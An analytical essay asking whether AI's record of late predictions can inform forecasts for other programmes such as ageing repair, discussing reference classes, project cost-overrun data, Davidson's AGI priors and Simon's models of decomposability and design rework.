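# AI as a Comparison Class for Other Engineering Programmes, and Why Decomposability Matters for Predicting Success

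## The question and the ideas it depends on

People often judge a large and unfamiliar engineering programme, such as an effort to repair the damage of ageing or to build machines atom by atom, by how other ambitious programmes turned out. Artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to make machines do what otherwise takes a human mind, is a common comparison because its early leaders promised a great deal and delivered late. Defenders of the newer programme often answer that AI was late because its researchers wrongly assumed that intelligence divides into simple sub-problems. Their own programme does divide this way, they say, so AI's history has no bearing on it.

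Whether this answer works depends on how one programme's history can inform a forecast about another, and on what it means for a problem to be decomposable.

### The argument from AI's record

AI research took its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and within about a decade prominent researchers were predicting when it would succeed. *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (American Heritage, 2001) describes two of these predictions. Marvin Minsky, who headed the AI laboratory at MIT, said in 1967 that the problem would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Around the same time, the computer scientist Herbert Simon promised that by 1985 machines would be capable of any work a man can do. By 1982 Minsky was calling the AI problem "one of the hardest science has ever undertaken", and the machines Simon promised did not exist by 1985.

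The pattern continued after those two men's forecasts. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, describes how AI has swung several times between "AI springs" of optimism and heavy investment and "AI winters" of disappointment and reduced funding. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda for studying such forecasts, rates most earlier attempts as not very effective, but makes an exception for a forecast in the 1995 edition of Russell and Norvig's standard textbook.

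With X standing for the newer programme, the argument runs as follows.

1. Leading AI researchers of the 1960s promised machines with human-level abilities within a generation or less.
2. They were wrong, and stayed wrong for decades.
3. The advocates of X now make a promise of the same kind: something unprecedented, and soon.
4. Promises of the same kind tend to meet similar fates.
5. So outsiders should trust the promised date for X less than its advocates ask them to.

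The conclusion only justifies being less confident in predictions of X. The premises don't imply that X is impossible, and it could still arrive thirty years late.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which puts AI and X in one *comparison class* (many writers say "reference class"). A comparison class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one for their outcomes to inform a forecast. For example, a commuter who wonders whether tomorrow's 8:05 train will be late can use that train's last thirty weekday runs. The *base rate* is the share of cases in the class that had a given outcome. If the 8:05 ran late on six of those thirty days, the base rate of lateness is one in five.

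Thirty runs of one train resemble each other far more than AI resembles a medical programme, though. AI by itself is a single case, which isn't enough to estimate a meaningful rate, so a forecaster has to add other cases, and the choice of cases matters a great deal. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), a sceptical paper about the arrival of human-level AI, lists AI's missed predictions (self-driving cars in 1958 and again in 2016, medical diagnosis) alongside commercial hydrogen cars, flying cars, moon bases and anti-ageing therapies, all of which some otherwise intelligent experts thought were imminent. The same passage also cites experts who declared flight and spaceflight impossible and were quickly proved wrong. A forecaster who collects only the late promises will therefore be more pessimistic than one who collects only the refuted claims of impossibility.

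The physicist Richard Jones made a similar argument in 2008, in the comments under his blog post *Coming soon (or not)*. He was writing about the Singularity, a hypothesised moment when self-improving machine intelligence outruns human understanding, and about the promises of radical life extension that accompany it. He compared these with earlier promises of eternal life rather than with AI's record. People have been promising eternal life for a long time, Jones wrote, so the first question for anyone who knows that history is "what's different, this time round?"

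This is a fair question, and a defender of X who points to divisibility is trying to answer it. Premise 2 needs a caution first, because AI's record has changed sharply since about 2020, as systems that learn from very large amounts of data began to do tasks that earlier systems had failed at for decades. Any comparison with AI therefore needs a date. The field was a case of missed promises in 1990 but is a much more mixed one in 2026.

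Some writers already make the comparison in the opposite direction. The essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* draws on nanotechnology's record for lessons that might apply to AI. In an article on the trajectories of new technologies, Klaessig uses the example of driverless cars to sketch a future path for AI, then compares that path with those nanotechnology and biotechnology have taken.

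### The reply, and what it means to divide

The defender's reply is shorter than the argument.

1. AI was late because its researchers assumed that intelligence divides into simple sub-problems, and it does not.
2. X does divide into sub-problems that people can solve separately.
3. So AI's record does not carry over to X.

When a crew builds a long bridge in spans, engineers can design a span, build it and load it with trucks before anyone starts on the next. If the fourth span has a bad weld, the crew can repair that span alone. In a sauce, every ingredient changes the taste of the others. Salt mutes bitterness, lemon changes how sweet the sauce seems, and ten more minutes on the stove concentrate everything, so the cook can't settle the amount of lemon first and then leave it alone.

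The bridge comes close to a *decomposable problem*, one that people can solve by solving its parts separately and combining the solutions. Addressing two hundred wedding invitations is an almost pure everyday example. If five friends take forty each, the job is done when the last one finishes.

The sauce differs in its *coupling*, the degree to which a change in one part forces or causes changes in another. A fitted sheet slightly too small for its mattress has high coupling, because pulling down one corner pops another loose.

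Coupling is often low because the parts have a good *interface*, meaning the agreed points at which they affect one another. With a wall socket, for example, a lamp maker needs to know the voltage and the shape of the plug, but nothing about what is behind the wall. The bridge has interfaces at its piers, where neighbouring spans rest. As long as every team keeps to the agreed heights and loads there, no team needs to know much about another's work. The saucepan has no such interfaces, because everything in it affects everything else.

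Few real problems are either fully decomposable or not decomposable at all. Simon had already named systems whose parts affect each other only weakly "near-decomposable" when he made his prediction about the machines of 1985. *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer, 2023) draws finer distinctions. It surveys methods by which programs learn through trial and reward, and places the problems those programs face on a spectrum of decomposability with four positions: latent, factored, relational and modular. Roughly, at the latent end the learner meets the problem as one block whose structure is hidden, and at the modular end the problem divides into sub-tasks.

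One of their examples complicates the reply. A program that picks lessons for a pupil can treat the task as a single undivided problem, or it can use what its designers know about separate subject areas and the links between skills, even though the pupil is the same. Divisibility therefore depends partly on how someone has framed the problem, and the claim "X does divide" is incomplete until its author names the division and estimates how much coupling remains between the parts.

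People also argue about divisibility by distinguishing complicated systems from complex ones. A *complicated system*, such as a mechanical watch, has many parts that interact in fixed, knowable ways, so an analyst can study it piece by piece. In a *complex system*, the important behaviour arises from changing interactions, and nobody can work it out by studying the parts separately. A dinner party conversation is complex in this sense because the guests keep responding to one another, so knowing about each guest individually would not let the host predict how the conversation will go.

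Complex systems tend to show *emergent behaviour*, which is behaviour of the whole that no part shows alone. For example, motorway traffic can jam without an accident or roadworks because drivers brake in response to each other's braking.

### Three claims in one reply

The reply depends on three claims. The first is that AI was late because people wrongly assumed the work could be divided. The second is that X can be divided. The third is that divisibility makes a programme more likely to succeed, or at least to keep to its dates. The third claim isn't among the reply's stated premises, but without it the difference between AI and X has no bearing on the forecast. Any one of the claims could be false even if the other two are true.

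The defender's account of the history has serious, though not complete, support. *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, Boer and Sileno's chapter on what AI design and social institutions can borrow from each other, describes early AI as an exercise in "functional decomposition", in which researchers tried to assemble intelligence from smaller functions that simple, well-understood modules would carry out. When pieces of knowledge inside such a system interacted in ways the designers had not foreseen, construction of the larger function could fail catastrophically. But the chapter also observes that specialised skills such as playing chess can often stand alone, so some of intelligence could be divided into parts, and the trouble lay in joining those parts into something general.

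Mitchell offers a different diagnosis. She writes that one reason for the cycles of hope and disappointment is our limited understanding of the nature and complexity of intelligence itself. The two accounts overlap, because people who don't understand a problem will probably divide it in the wrong places, but they lead to different lessons. If Mitchell's account is the better one, AI's record belongs in a class of programmes whose builders did not understand their target. X may belong there too, even if it can be divided into sub-problems and dividing it helps. To show otherwise, its defenders would need more than a list of sub-problems. They would have to show that they understand ageing, say, or chemistry at the scale of single molecules.

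The claim that X divides has a well-known example in the work of Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner for research into reversing ageing. According to a profile in MIT Technology Review, de Grey came to see ageing as a fairly small set of accumulating molecular and cellular changes, each potentially open to repair, and reasoned that anyone who knew all the components might be able to design a remedy for each. To Smithsonian Magazine he compared the body to a vintage car, which lasts far beyond its warranty because owners keep maintaining the parts. (De Grey spent several years as a computer scientist in AI before he turned to ageing.)

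A list of components is a start, but it gives little information about how the parts affect one another. If the remedy for one kind of damage makes another kind worse, the programme is hard to decompose, however complete the list. Early AI researchers had a list as well. Boer and Sileno report that logical inference and knowledge structures seemed the obvious building blocks, partly because of introspection and common-sense psychology. Those researchers would have told any sceptic that their problem divided into parts. A sceptic about X can therefore extend the original argument to the claim that X is decomposable, since a similar claim, made confidently, failed in AI's case. The defender needs evidence about the links between parts, ideally from some parts that people have already built and joined.

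The causal claim seems to me the weakest of the lot, if "division helps" has to mean "division is enough".

A ten-span bridge can't carry traffic until all ten spans are finished. If each span independently has a 90% chance of being ready by the promised date, the whole bridge has about a 35% chance (0.9^10). If the ground under one pier can't hold a foundation, the other nine spans can be finished and still be unusable. Hydrogen cars divide into tank, fuel cell and motor about as cleanly as petrol cars divide into their own parts, yet they are among the technologies that were expected soon and did not arrive.

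Nanotechnology is a harder case. In 2005 the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected "full molecular nanotechnology" around 2025 and superhuman AI in 2029. In *The slow road to digital matter*, Jones finds AI's progress over those twenty years huge and beyond doubt, while the engineer K. Eric Drexler's plan to apply the principles of mechanical engineering to chemistry remains largely unrealised. Mechanical engineering works with separately designed parts, so on the causal claim Drexler's programme should have had the advantage. A defender of the claim could answer that the programme was never really divisible, since in the warm, wet setting of a living cell, Brownian motion (the random jostling of molecules) and strong surface forces act on every part at once. This would preserve the causal claim, but the defender would have to concede that a programme can look divisible on paper for decades when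 it isn't.

People can also succeed without dividing a problem into parts, as cooks do when they make a good sauce by tasting the whole pot and adjusting. Boer and Sileno similarly describe machine learning, the approach behind AI's recent progress, as aiming to reproduce intelligent behaviour while largely giving up on building it from planned parts. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that complexity rules out human-level AI altogether, because nobody can perfectly model or emulate the complex human neurocognitive system. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, answers that they show only a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques and have not excluded other kinds of theory. If Rapaport is right, another method may still work on a system that one method cannot analyse into parts.

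A defender who establishes all three claims shows only that AI does not belong in the comparison class. The promised date for X still rests on its advocates' word. Forecasting whether X will meet that date requires finding other programmes that divided into parts as X does and counting how many met their promised dates.

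## How a comparison class turns past programmes into a forecast

Forecasters call this kind of counting the *outside view*. The idea goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued in the 1970s that planners pay too much attention to the details of their own project and too little to how similar projects went.

A couple who want to know how long their new kitchen will take can add up the steps, such as two days to strip out the old units and a week for the plumber, and arrive at five weeks. This is the inside view. Or they can ask ten neighbours who have had kitchens fitted. If seven of the ten waited more than ten weeks, the couple should probably plan for more than ten, even if they can't say which step will run late. The neighbours' totals include delays that nobody plans for, such as a burst pipe. The Lowy Institute's *Why big projects fail* makes the same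 point about large projects, arguing that the final costs of similar projects include the cost of some problems that nobody could have named in advance.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, turned the idea into a planning procedure called reference class forecasting. The planner chooses a class of finished projects, collects their outcomes, and estimates where the new project will fall among them.

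The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019) uses past dam projects to forecast the cost of a hydroelectric scheme in Canada. Those dams cost on average 96% more than estimated, with a median overrun of 32%. Canadian projects also tended to overrun, so a Canadian planner had no good reason to ignore the pattern. On these figures, a planner who wants an even chance of staying within budget should add about a third to the estimate. Budgeting for the average overrun would mean nearly doubling it.

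The two figures differ so much because a few dams had very large cost overruns. In the sample of 245 large dams in *Big is Fragile* (2016), costs more than doubled for two dams in ten and more than tripled for one in ten.

### Cost overruns and modularity

Flyvbjerg's data seem to offer what the defender of a divisible programme needs, because the projects that divide most neatly also keep closest to their budgets. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, compare 11,011 projects of 23 types. They divide each project's actual cost by the estimate at the final decision to build, after removing inflation. Some of their results, rounded:

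| Project type | Projects | Average overrun | Share more than 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Pipelines | 437 | 14% | 10% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Fossil thermal power | 136 | 18% | 15% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |

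*The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024) gives nearly the same averages and adds that 61% of solar projects, 45% of wind projects and no Olympic Games came in on or under budget. The average overrun for IT projects is close to that for dams, but fewer than a fifth of IT projects went more than 50% over budget, so a minority of extreme cases must be pulling the average up.

Flyvbjerg and his co-authors explain the ranking by modularity. They define a module as a unit whose elements connect strongly with one another and weakly with elements elsewhere, which is close to Simon's near-decomposable system. Solar farms are their clearest case, since a builder repeats one cell to make a panel, the panel to make an array, and the array to make a farm. Problems in one module mostly stay there, and workers get better with each repetition. The opposite is bespoke work tailored to a single context, as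 with most dams and nuclear plants.

To test this, Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared four project types (solar, wind, electricity transmission and pipelines) with the other nineteen. The average overrun was 12% for the four and 54% for the rest. They also fitted a Pareto distribution to the projects that went over budget. The share of these projects whose cost exceeds *x* times the estimate shrinks in proportion to *x* raised to the power −α, so a larger α means fewer extreme overruns. They found α = 2.63 for the four modular types and 0.97 for the rest. Doubling *x* therefore cuts the share of projects above that threshold about sixfold in the first group and about in half in the second. When α is 1 or less, the theoretical average is infinite. In practice, new extreme overruns keep shifting the average of past cases, so it predicts the next project's overrun poorly.

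The evidence that modularity is the cause is weaker than it looks from these numbers. The paper acknowledges that there is no accepted way to measure how modular a project is, so its authors looked at the ranked table, judged that the best performers were modular, and put the top four types in one group. Those four would beat the rest whatever they had in common. Only one percentage point separates pipelines (14%), in the modular group, from roads (15%), in the other. Pipelines make up 437 of the 612 projects in the modular group, and IT makes up just over half of the other group, so the test largely compares pipelines with IT. IT also fits poorly in the non-modular group, because programmers have long built software out of modules.

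Size is one rival explanation. Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects* reports a comparison in which average capacity was 1,865 megawatts for hydroelectric projects, 987 for nuclear plants, 710 for thermal plants, and less than 40 for wind or solar projects. Smaller projects had smaller and less frequent overruns. But thermal plants aren't much smaller than nuclear ones, and their average overrun in Flyvbjerg's table is 18%, compared with 120% for nuclear, so size can't be the whole explanation. Size is also hard to separate from modularity, because builders can stop a solar farm at almost any size but must finish a reactor before it is useful.

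Site-specific work matters too. A dam has to fit its valley, and unexpected rock conditions can force changes to the design even if the engineers have divided it well. Flyvbjerg would count this as part of being bespoke. Regulation is more of a separate cause. If a regulator changes a safety rule while a reactor is half built, the builders may have to redo finished work, and the table doesn't separate that cost from the others.

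Overruns can also come from the motives of the people who make the estimates. *Geographical Variation in Project Cost Performance* (2013) distinguishes technical explanations of overruns (honest forecasting errors) from psychological and political-economic ones, and does not dispute the general belief that the political-economic kind matters most. On that view, promoters understate costs to get a project approved, so an overrun partly reflects how badly they needed approval. Advocates of a speculative research programme also need approval, and dividing the programme into parts would not make their promises more candid.

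Even if modularity is the cause, Flyvbjerg's data support the case for X less than they seem to. The builder of a solar farm repeats a solved problem thousands of times. A programme that divides into, say, seven kinds of biological damage has seven different problems, some of them unsolved, so it benefits little from repetition. The table also mostly covers kinds of things that people had built before, and it measures cost until a project goes into service, so a research programme that never produces anything that works would not appear in it.

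### Choosing among classes

The choice of class is a difficulty even for something as ordinary as a dam. Muskrat Falls is a dam, a Canadian energy project and a large public work, and each of those classes has its own rate of overrun. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*: any single case belongs to many classes, the classes have different rates, and the case doesn't come with a label for the right one. (More data can move the rate within one class as well. The average overrun for rail fell from 45% to 34% when researchers moved to a larger database.)

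The reference class problem clearly arises when probability is defined as the frequency of an outcome in a class. Hájek (2007) argues that it also arises, in another form, for versions of the view that probability is a personal degree of belief, and for versions of most other accounts. The accounts that avoid it, he says, don't make clear why probability should guide anyone's decisions. If he is right, a forecaster can't avoid the problem by choosing another definition of probability, and has to give reasons for thinking that one resemblance matters more than another.

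Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, observe that people who take the outside view rarely justify their groupings beyond general plausibility. Kurzweil grouped AI with transistor counts and hard drives, which improved exponentially, and concluded that AI would too. The economist Robin Hanson placed it in a series of great transformations in human history, such as farming and industry, and used their timing to predict the next one. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, writing in 1965, used AI's own short history, in which he saw early successes lead to lofty claims and then to disappointment. These three outside views of AI produced very different expectations.

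Armstrong and his co-authors suggest testing groupings like these by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would have survived. Industrialisation might have come much later if Europe had had little coal, so the intervals in Hanson's series look partly accidental. It is harder to think of a small change in history that would have disrupted Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

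The plan for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop raises the same difficulty. Its organisers had a record of making hard problems tractable with simple models, and Armstrong and colleagues think the organisers implicitly used that record as their comparison class. In an online discussion of such predictions, one commenter proposed a different class: ambitious scientific and industrial projects such as the Manhattan Project and Japan's failed Fifth Generation computer project. The commenter argued that the plan was more like an industrial project estimate than an ordinary long-range prediction because it specified a scope, a number of people and a schedule. The commenter left out the Moon landing because they saw it as scaling up known methods.

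One success and one failure give a base rate of one in two, and adding the Moon landing raises it to two in three. Neither figure is reliable, but the commenter's reason for excluding the Moon landing is good, and it also matters for divisible programmes. A ten-person summer study is also a much smaller undertaking than the whole effort to build a thinking machine, so a class that suits one may be wrong for the other.

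### A worked forecast from 2021

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) shows how much the choice of comparison class can change a probability estimate for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Davidson asks what someone should believe in 2021 if they had been isolated since 1956 and had heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that AGI had not arrived.

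Davidson starts with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If we know nothing about an event's yearly chance except that it has not happened for *n* years, the rule gives it a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) next year. After 64 years without AGI, that is 1/66 for the next year and about 20% for the 16 years to the end of 2036. But the same rule implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance of arriving within ten, which nobody who knows how ambitious research usually goes would accept.

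Davidson's remedy is to take the first-year chance from comparison classes. Call it 1/*N*. In the simplest version of his rule, the chance of success in the next year, after *n* failed years, is 1/(*N* + *n*), so the chance of another failure is (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*). To get the chance of *m* more failures in a row, multiply *m* such fractions, with *n* rising by one each time. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves:

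chance of success within *m* more years = 1 − (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

*N* also has an intuitive meaning, since the rule gives an even chance of success within the first *N* − 1 years. With *n* = 64 and *m* = 16:

| *N* | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 | Where the value of *N* comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15% | Illustration only: Davidson finds anything below 50 hard to justify |
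| 50 | 12% | Optimistic reading of ambitious STEM goals |
| 170 | 6% | Notable mathematical conjectures |
| 300 | 4% | Conservative reading of ambitious STEM goals, and Davidson's central value |
| 1,000 | 1.5% | Cautious end of Davidson's preferred range |

Davidson considers the most informative comparison class to be ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious STEM field is explicitly trying to build. He lists eleven past examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. The list includes only successes, so he adjusts for fields that failed in his conservative reading. His best data come from mathematical conjectures, but he doubts that proving one is much like building AGI. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

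The rule also shows how much AI's lateness should count. With *N* = 300, sixty-four years of failure lower the yearly chance of success from 1/300 to 1/364, a drop of less than a fifth. Someone who expected the work to take centuries has learned little from six decades without success. AI's record is therefore strong evidence against the people who promised quick results, but much weaker evidence about how hard AI was.

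Readers raised several objections. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the method, denied that a "first trial" at building AGI is a clear enough event to have a probability. The method may also count the same failure twice, since people now call AGI highly ambitious partly because decades of work did not produce it. A commenter on Davidson's forum post, *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, noted that the same starting point should apply to other technologies in the same classes, such as a set of treatments that extend life faster than people age. Under this method, anyone defending a more favourable forecast for such a programme has to show that it belongs in a different class.

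These forecasts are from March 2021 and are out of date as estimates for AI. Davidson deliberately left out what AI systems could do and how fast they were improving, which is the part of AI's record that has changed most since then. His overall estimate, which also counted trials by researchers' working years and by computing power, was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. It fell to 4.6% when he also assumed that AGI would not arrive by 2025.

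### Dividing the forecast and dividing the work

Divisibility might matter to a forecaster more directly, by making a programme easier to judge. Armstrong and colleagues reproduce the psychologist James Shanteau's list of conditions that affect how well experts judge. Experts do well when tasks repeat, feedback is available, the problem is decomposable, and the things they are judging don't change. They do badly when the first three conditions are absent.

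AI forecasters work under conditions that are mostly bad for prediction, and their record is consistent with that. Armstrong and his co-authors examined 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when AI would arrive. Excluding dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' dates and 27 years for non-experts'. More than a third of all the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made.

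But decomposability is only one of ten conditions on Shanteau's list. Someone estimating the cost of a solar farm also has repetition and plenty of feedback, which could explain much of solar's good record in Flyvbjerg's table. The leader of a first-of-its-kind programme has neither, however well the work divides into parts.

Shanteau's condition also concerns the expert's task, and a forecaster's task is to make the forecast. A forecaster can divide a question into steps even when nobody can divide the work. Armstrong and colleagues recommend doing so, but the results can be erratic. In *How Not To Predict The Future*, Hickman describes using two methods to estimate the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, both of which she found plausible. Multiplying six conditional steps gave her 16.1%, and using a colleague's division into motive, means and opportunity gave her 1.7%.

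Davidson tried something similar with AGI by supposing that it has several independent requirements. He kept the chance of success in the first hundred years fixed and found that, for *N* = 300, the chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one requirement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. The chance rises because a programme with many requirements is unlikely to succeed early, so more of the fixed chance falls in later decades. Davidson assumed no knowledge of how many requirements researchers had already met, and evidence that several were still unmet could lower the estimate considerably.

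If a programme really consists of separate parts, outsiders can count the finished ones and see how fast the count is rising, which can help forecasters. Davidson agrees that his method is less useful when someone can measure progress this way. For a defender of X, a record of finished parts would be better evidence than any argument about which class X belongs in.

The count is informative only if the remaining parts resemble the finished ones. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish goals that need "grind", where people can be confident that hard work and resources will suffice, from goals that need insight, an idea nobody has had yet. Managers are often quite good at estimating grind, at least for projects they aren't directly involved in, but nobody has a good way to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture unproven since the nineteenth century. The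 distinction is a matter of degree. It is also the commenter's reason for not grouping the Moon landing with the Manhattan Project.

A problem can divide perfectly into separate parts and still need insight. Someone tracing their eight great-grandparents has eight separate searches. Seven may take a few afternoons each in well-kept archives, while the eighth ancestor came from a village whose records burned. With seven of the eight found, the researcher still doesn't know when, or whether, they will find the last one.

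## When a problem can be divided, and what the remaining links cost

The eight searches in that family tree never interfere with one another, but the parts of an engineering programme are rarely so independent. Four mathematical models help estimate how much work dividing a problem saves and how much the remaining links add back. Each is simple enough to try with small numbers, and each fails at a different point.

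### The two watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) tells a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning both with orders, and Hora prospers while Tempus loses his shop. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds units of ten parts that hold together by themselves, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only his work on the current unit.

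Suppose there is a 1% chance of a call each time a watchmaker places a part. Let S(*k*) be the average number of placements it takes to get *k* parts together. Adding the last part succeeds 99% of the time, so it takes 1/0.99 tries on average, and before each try the watchmaker has to assemble the other *k* − 1 parts. Therefore

S(*k*) = (1/0.99) × (S(*k* − 1) + 1)

and, starting from S(0) = 0,

S(*n*) = (0.99^−*n* − 1) / 0.01

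For Tempus, with *n* = 1,000, this comes to about 2.3 million placements per watch. Hora needs 10.57 placements for each unit of ten. He makes 111 units per watch (a hundred small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), so a watch takes him about 1,170 placements. Hora is therefore nearly 2,000 times as fast.

Simon's own estimate was about 4,000. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of notes for an MIT course on computer systems, explains where the extra factor of two came from. Simon multiplied three ratios:

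- Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for every one that Tempus completes.
- Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly.
- Tempus loses about 20 times as much work per interruption (100 parts, compared with Hora's five).

Simon calculated all three ratios correctly, but the last is the wrong one for this purpose. Nine in ten of Hora's attempts finish without a call and take the full ten placements, so his average attempt takes about 9.6. Simon used five, which roughly halved Hora's workload and so doubled Hora's advantage.

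Hora's advantage also depends heavily on how often the phone rings. If the chance of a call is one in a thousand per part, Tempus needs about 1,720 placements and Hora about 1,116, so Hora is only about one and a half times as fast. If nobody calls, Tempus is faster, because Hora spends 110 extra placements joining units together. Dividing the work saves time only when interruptions would otherwise destroy more work than the joining adds.

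Simon's second example is closer to research. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each. A thief who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the thief can solve the dials one at a time, in about 500 attempts. The safe has ten separate dials in both cases, but the clicks let the thief check one dial before the others are right. A research programme gets a similar benefit from division only if its members can tell that a part works before they have the whole.

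The watchmaker story favours Hora most by assuming that he never has to reopen a finished unit because it doesn't fit its neighbour, so the coupling between finished units is zero. It also assumes that he knows from the start which ten parts belong together. Saltzer lists several objections to building in units that Simon's paper doesn't raise. A divided design may need more components, and it may rule out a function that the designer needed. It can also be very hard to find the right division among thousands of equally plausible wrong ones.

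Saltzer also points out that Simon was mainly explaining why the complex systems that survive tend to consist of units within units, rather than advising designers to start that way. If badly divided systems tend to disappear, the survivors will look well divided even if most attempts at division failed. The many successful modular systems are therefore weak evidence that a new problem can be divided.

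### Heat moving between rooms

Simon's second model allows some coupling to remain. He developed it with the economist Albert Ando in 1961, and it gives his term "near-decomposable" a mathematical form.

In a hypothetical building, the outer walls let no heat through, the walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room are at almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

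In this example, rooms A and B have two cubicles each. The table shows how fast heat flows between each pair of cubicles, in degrees per hour for each degree of temperature difference. The numbers are made up.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | – | 0 | 0.01 |
| B1 | 0.01 | 0 | – | 1 |
| B2 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

The large numbers are in two blocks on the diagonal, one per room, and everything outside the blocks is zero or small. Simon calls a table with this pattern a nearly decomposable matrix. Suppose the cubicles in room A start at 30 and 10 degrees, and those in room B at 20 and 0. The 20-degree difference within each room halves about every 21 minutes and is a twentieth of a degree after three hours. The difference between the two rooms' averages starts at 10 degrees and halves every 35 hours. It is still 9.4 degrees after three hours and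 about a third of a degree after a week.

Simon draws two general conclusions: each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to predict the rest. It makes no difference to room B whether the cubicles in room A began at 30 and 10 degrees or both at 20, because the average is the same.

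This result would let teams in an engineering programme work separately for months and then exchange a few totals, such as each part's weight or power draw, without knowing how the other teams had reached them. But according to *Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems*, a paper on simplifying models of changing systems, Simon and Ando proved it for nearly decomposable systems on the condition that each part has one significant "characteristic root". Roughly, each part must settle down until a single slowly changing quantity describes it, as the average temperature describes a room. If a part keeps several slow patterns of its own, one number isn't enough to describe it.

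The division into parts also depends on which links an analyst decides to ignore. In Simon's example, typical covalent bonds, which hold molecules together, have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, and hydrogen bonds have about 10. An analyst who ignores everything weaker than a covalent bond will find that the parts are molecules. But hydrogen bonds are weak only by comparison, and over a long enough time weak links can matter as much as the wall between the two rooms does after a week.

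Simon admits that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but he argues that they are common in nature. The economy fits the pattern well, with one exception he points out. Most industries strongly affect only a few others, but household consumption is strongly linked to most of them. A programme can have the same problem if its parts are otherwise independent but all depend strongly on one shared part.

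The model fails more seriously when applied to design work. Heat evens out differences, so a disturbance in one room is always weaker by the time it reaches the next, but a design change can grow as it spreads. If an engineer makes a bracket two millimetres thicker, a colleague may have to move a motor, and a third engineer may then have to redesign the casing.

### When work on one part undoes another

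Engineers often record such effects in a *design structure matrix*, a square table with one row and one column for each task. A mark means that the task in that row needs information from the task in that column. *A Model-Based Method for Organizing Tasks in Product Development* (Eppinger, Whitney and colleagues, 1993) uses the table to look for better sequences of tasks. More recently, *Managing Project Complexity Using a Matrix-Based Approach* (De Lessio, Ee and Shieh, 2025) applies a layered version to managing complex projects.

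Smith and Eppinger (1995), in *Identifying Controlling Features of Engineering Design Iteration*, explain the table with a simplified plan for designing a camera. The specifications need no input, and the overall concept needs only the specifications, so these two tasks can go first. But the shutter, viewfinder, body and film mechanism depend on one another, so no order lets every designer start with finished information. Somebody has to guess, and then redo part of the work if the guess is wrong.

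Smith and Eppinger estimate how much of this rework there will be. They assume that all the coupled tasks go on at the same time, in repeated passes. Work on one task creates a fixed proportion of rework for each task that depends on it, and these proportions stay the same from pass to pass. If **u** is the list of work in the first pass and A is the table of proportions, the second pass contains A**u**, the third contains A²**u**, and so on. The total is

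**u** + A**u** + A²**u** + … = (I − A)^−1 **u**

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. This is the matrix version of the familiar sum 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*), and it also has a finite answer only if the terms shrink fast enough. The exact condition is that the largest eigenvalue of A is below 1. Here, the largest eigenvalue is the factor by which the work eventually shrinks or grows from one pass to the next.

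In the camera example, a complete redesign of the shutter means redoing 30% of the viewfinder, and no part's redesign means redoing more than 50% of another. The largest eigenvalue is 0.67, so each pass eventually contains about two thirds as much work as the one before. By the end, the viewfinder has taken 3.8 times its original work, and even the film mechanism, the least affected part, has taken 2.4 times its original work.

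The effect of size is easiest to see when all the links are equal. Suppose that *n* teams each start with the same amount of work, and that whenever a team does its job, it creates 10% rework for every other team. Each team then receives 0.1(*n* − 1) units of new work for every unit that each team has just done, and its total is

1 / (1 − 0.1(*n* − 1))

| Teams | Work per team, as a multiple of the original job |
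|---|---|
| 2 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.67 |
| 8 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 10 |
| 11 | Never finishes |

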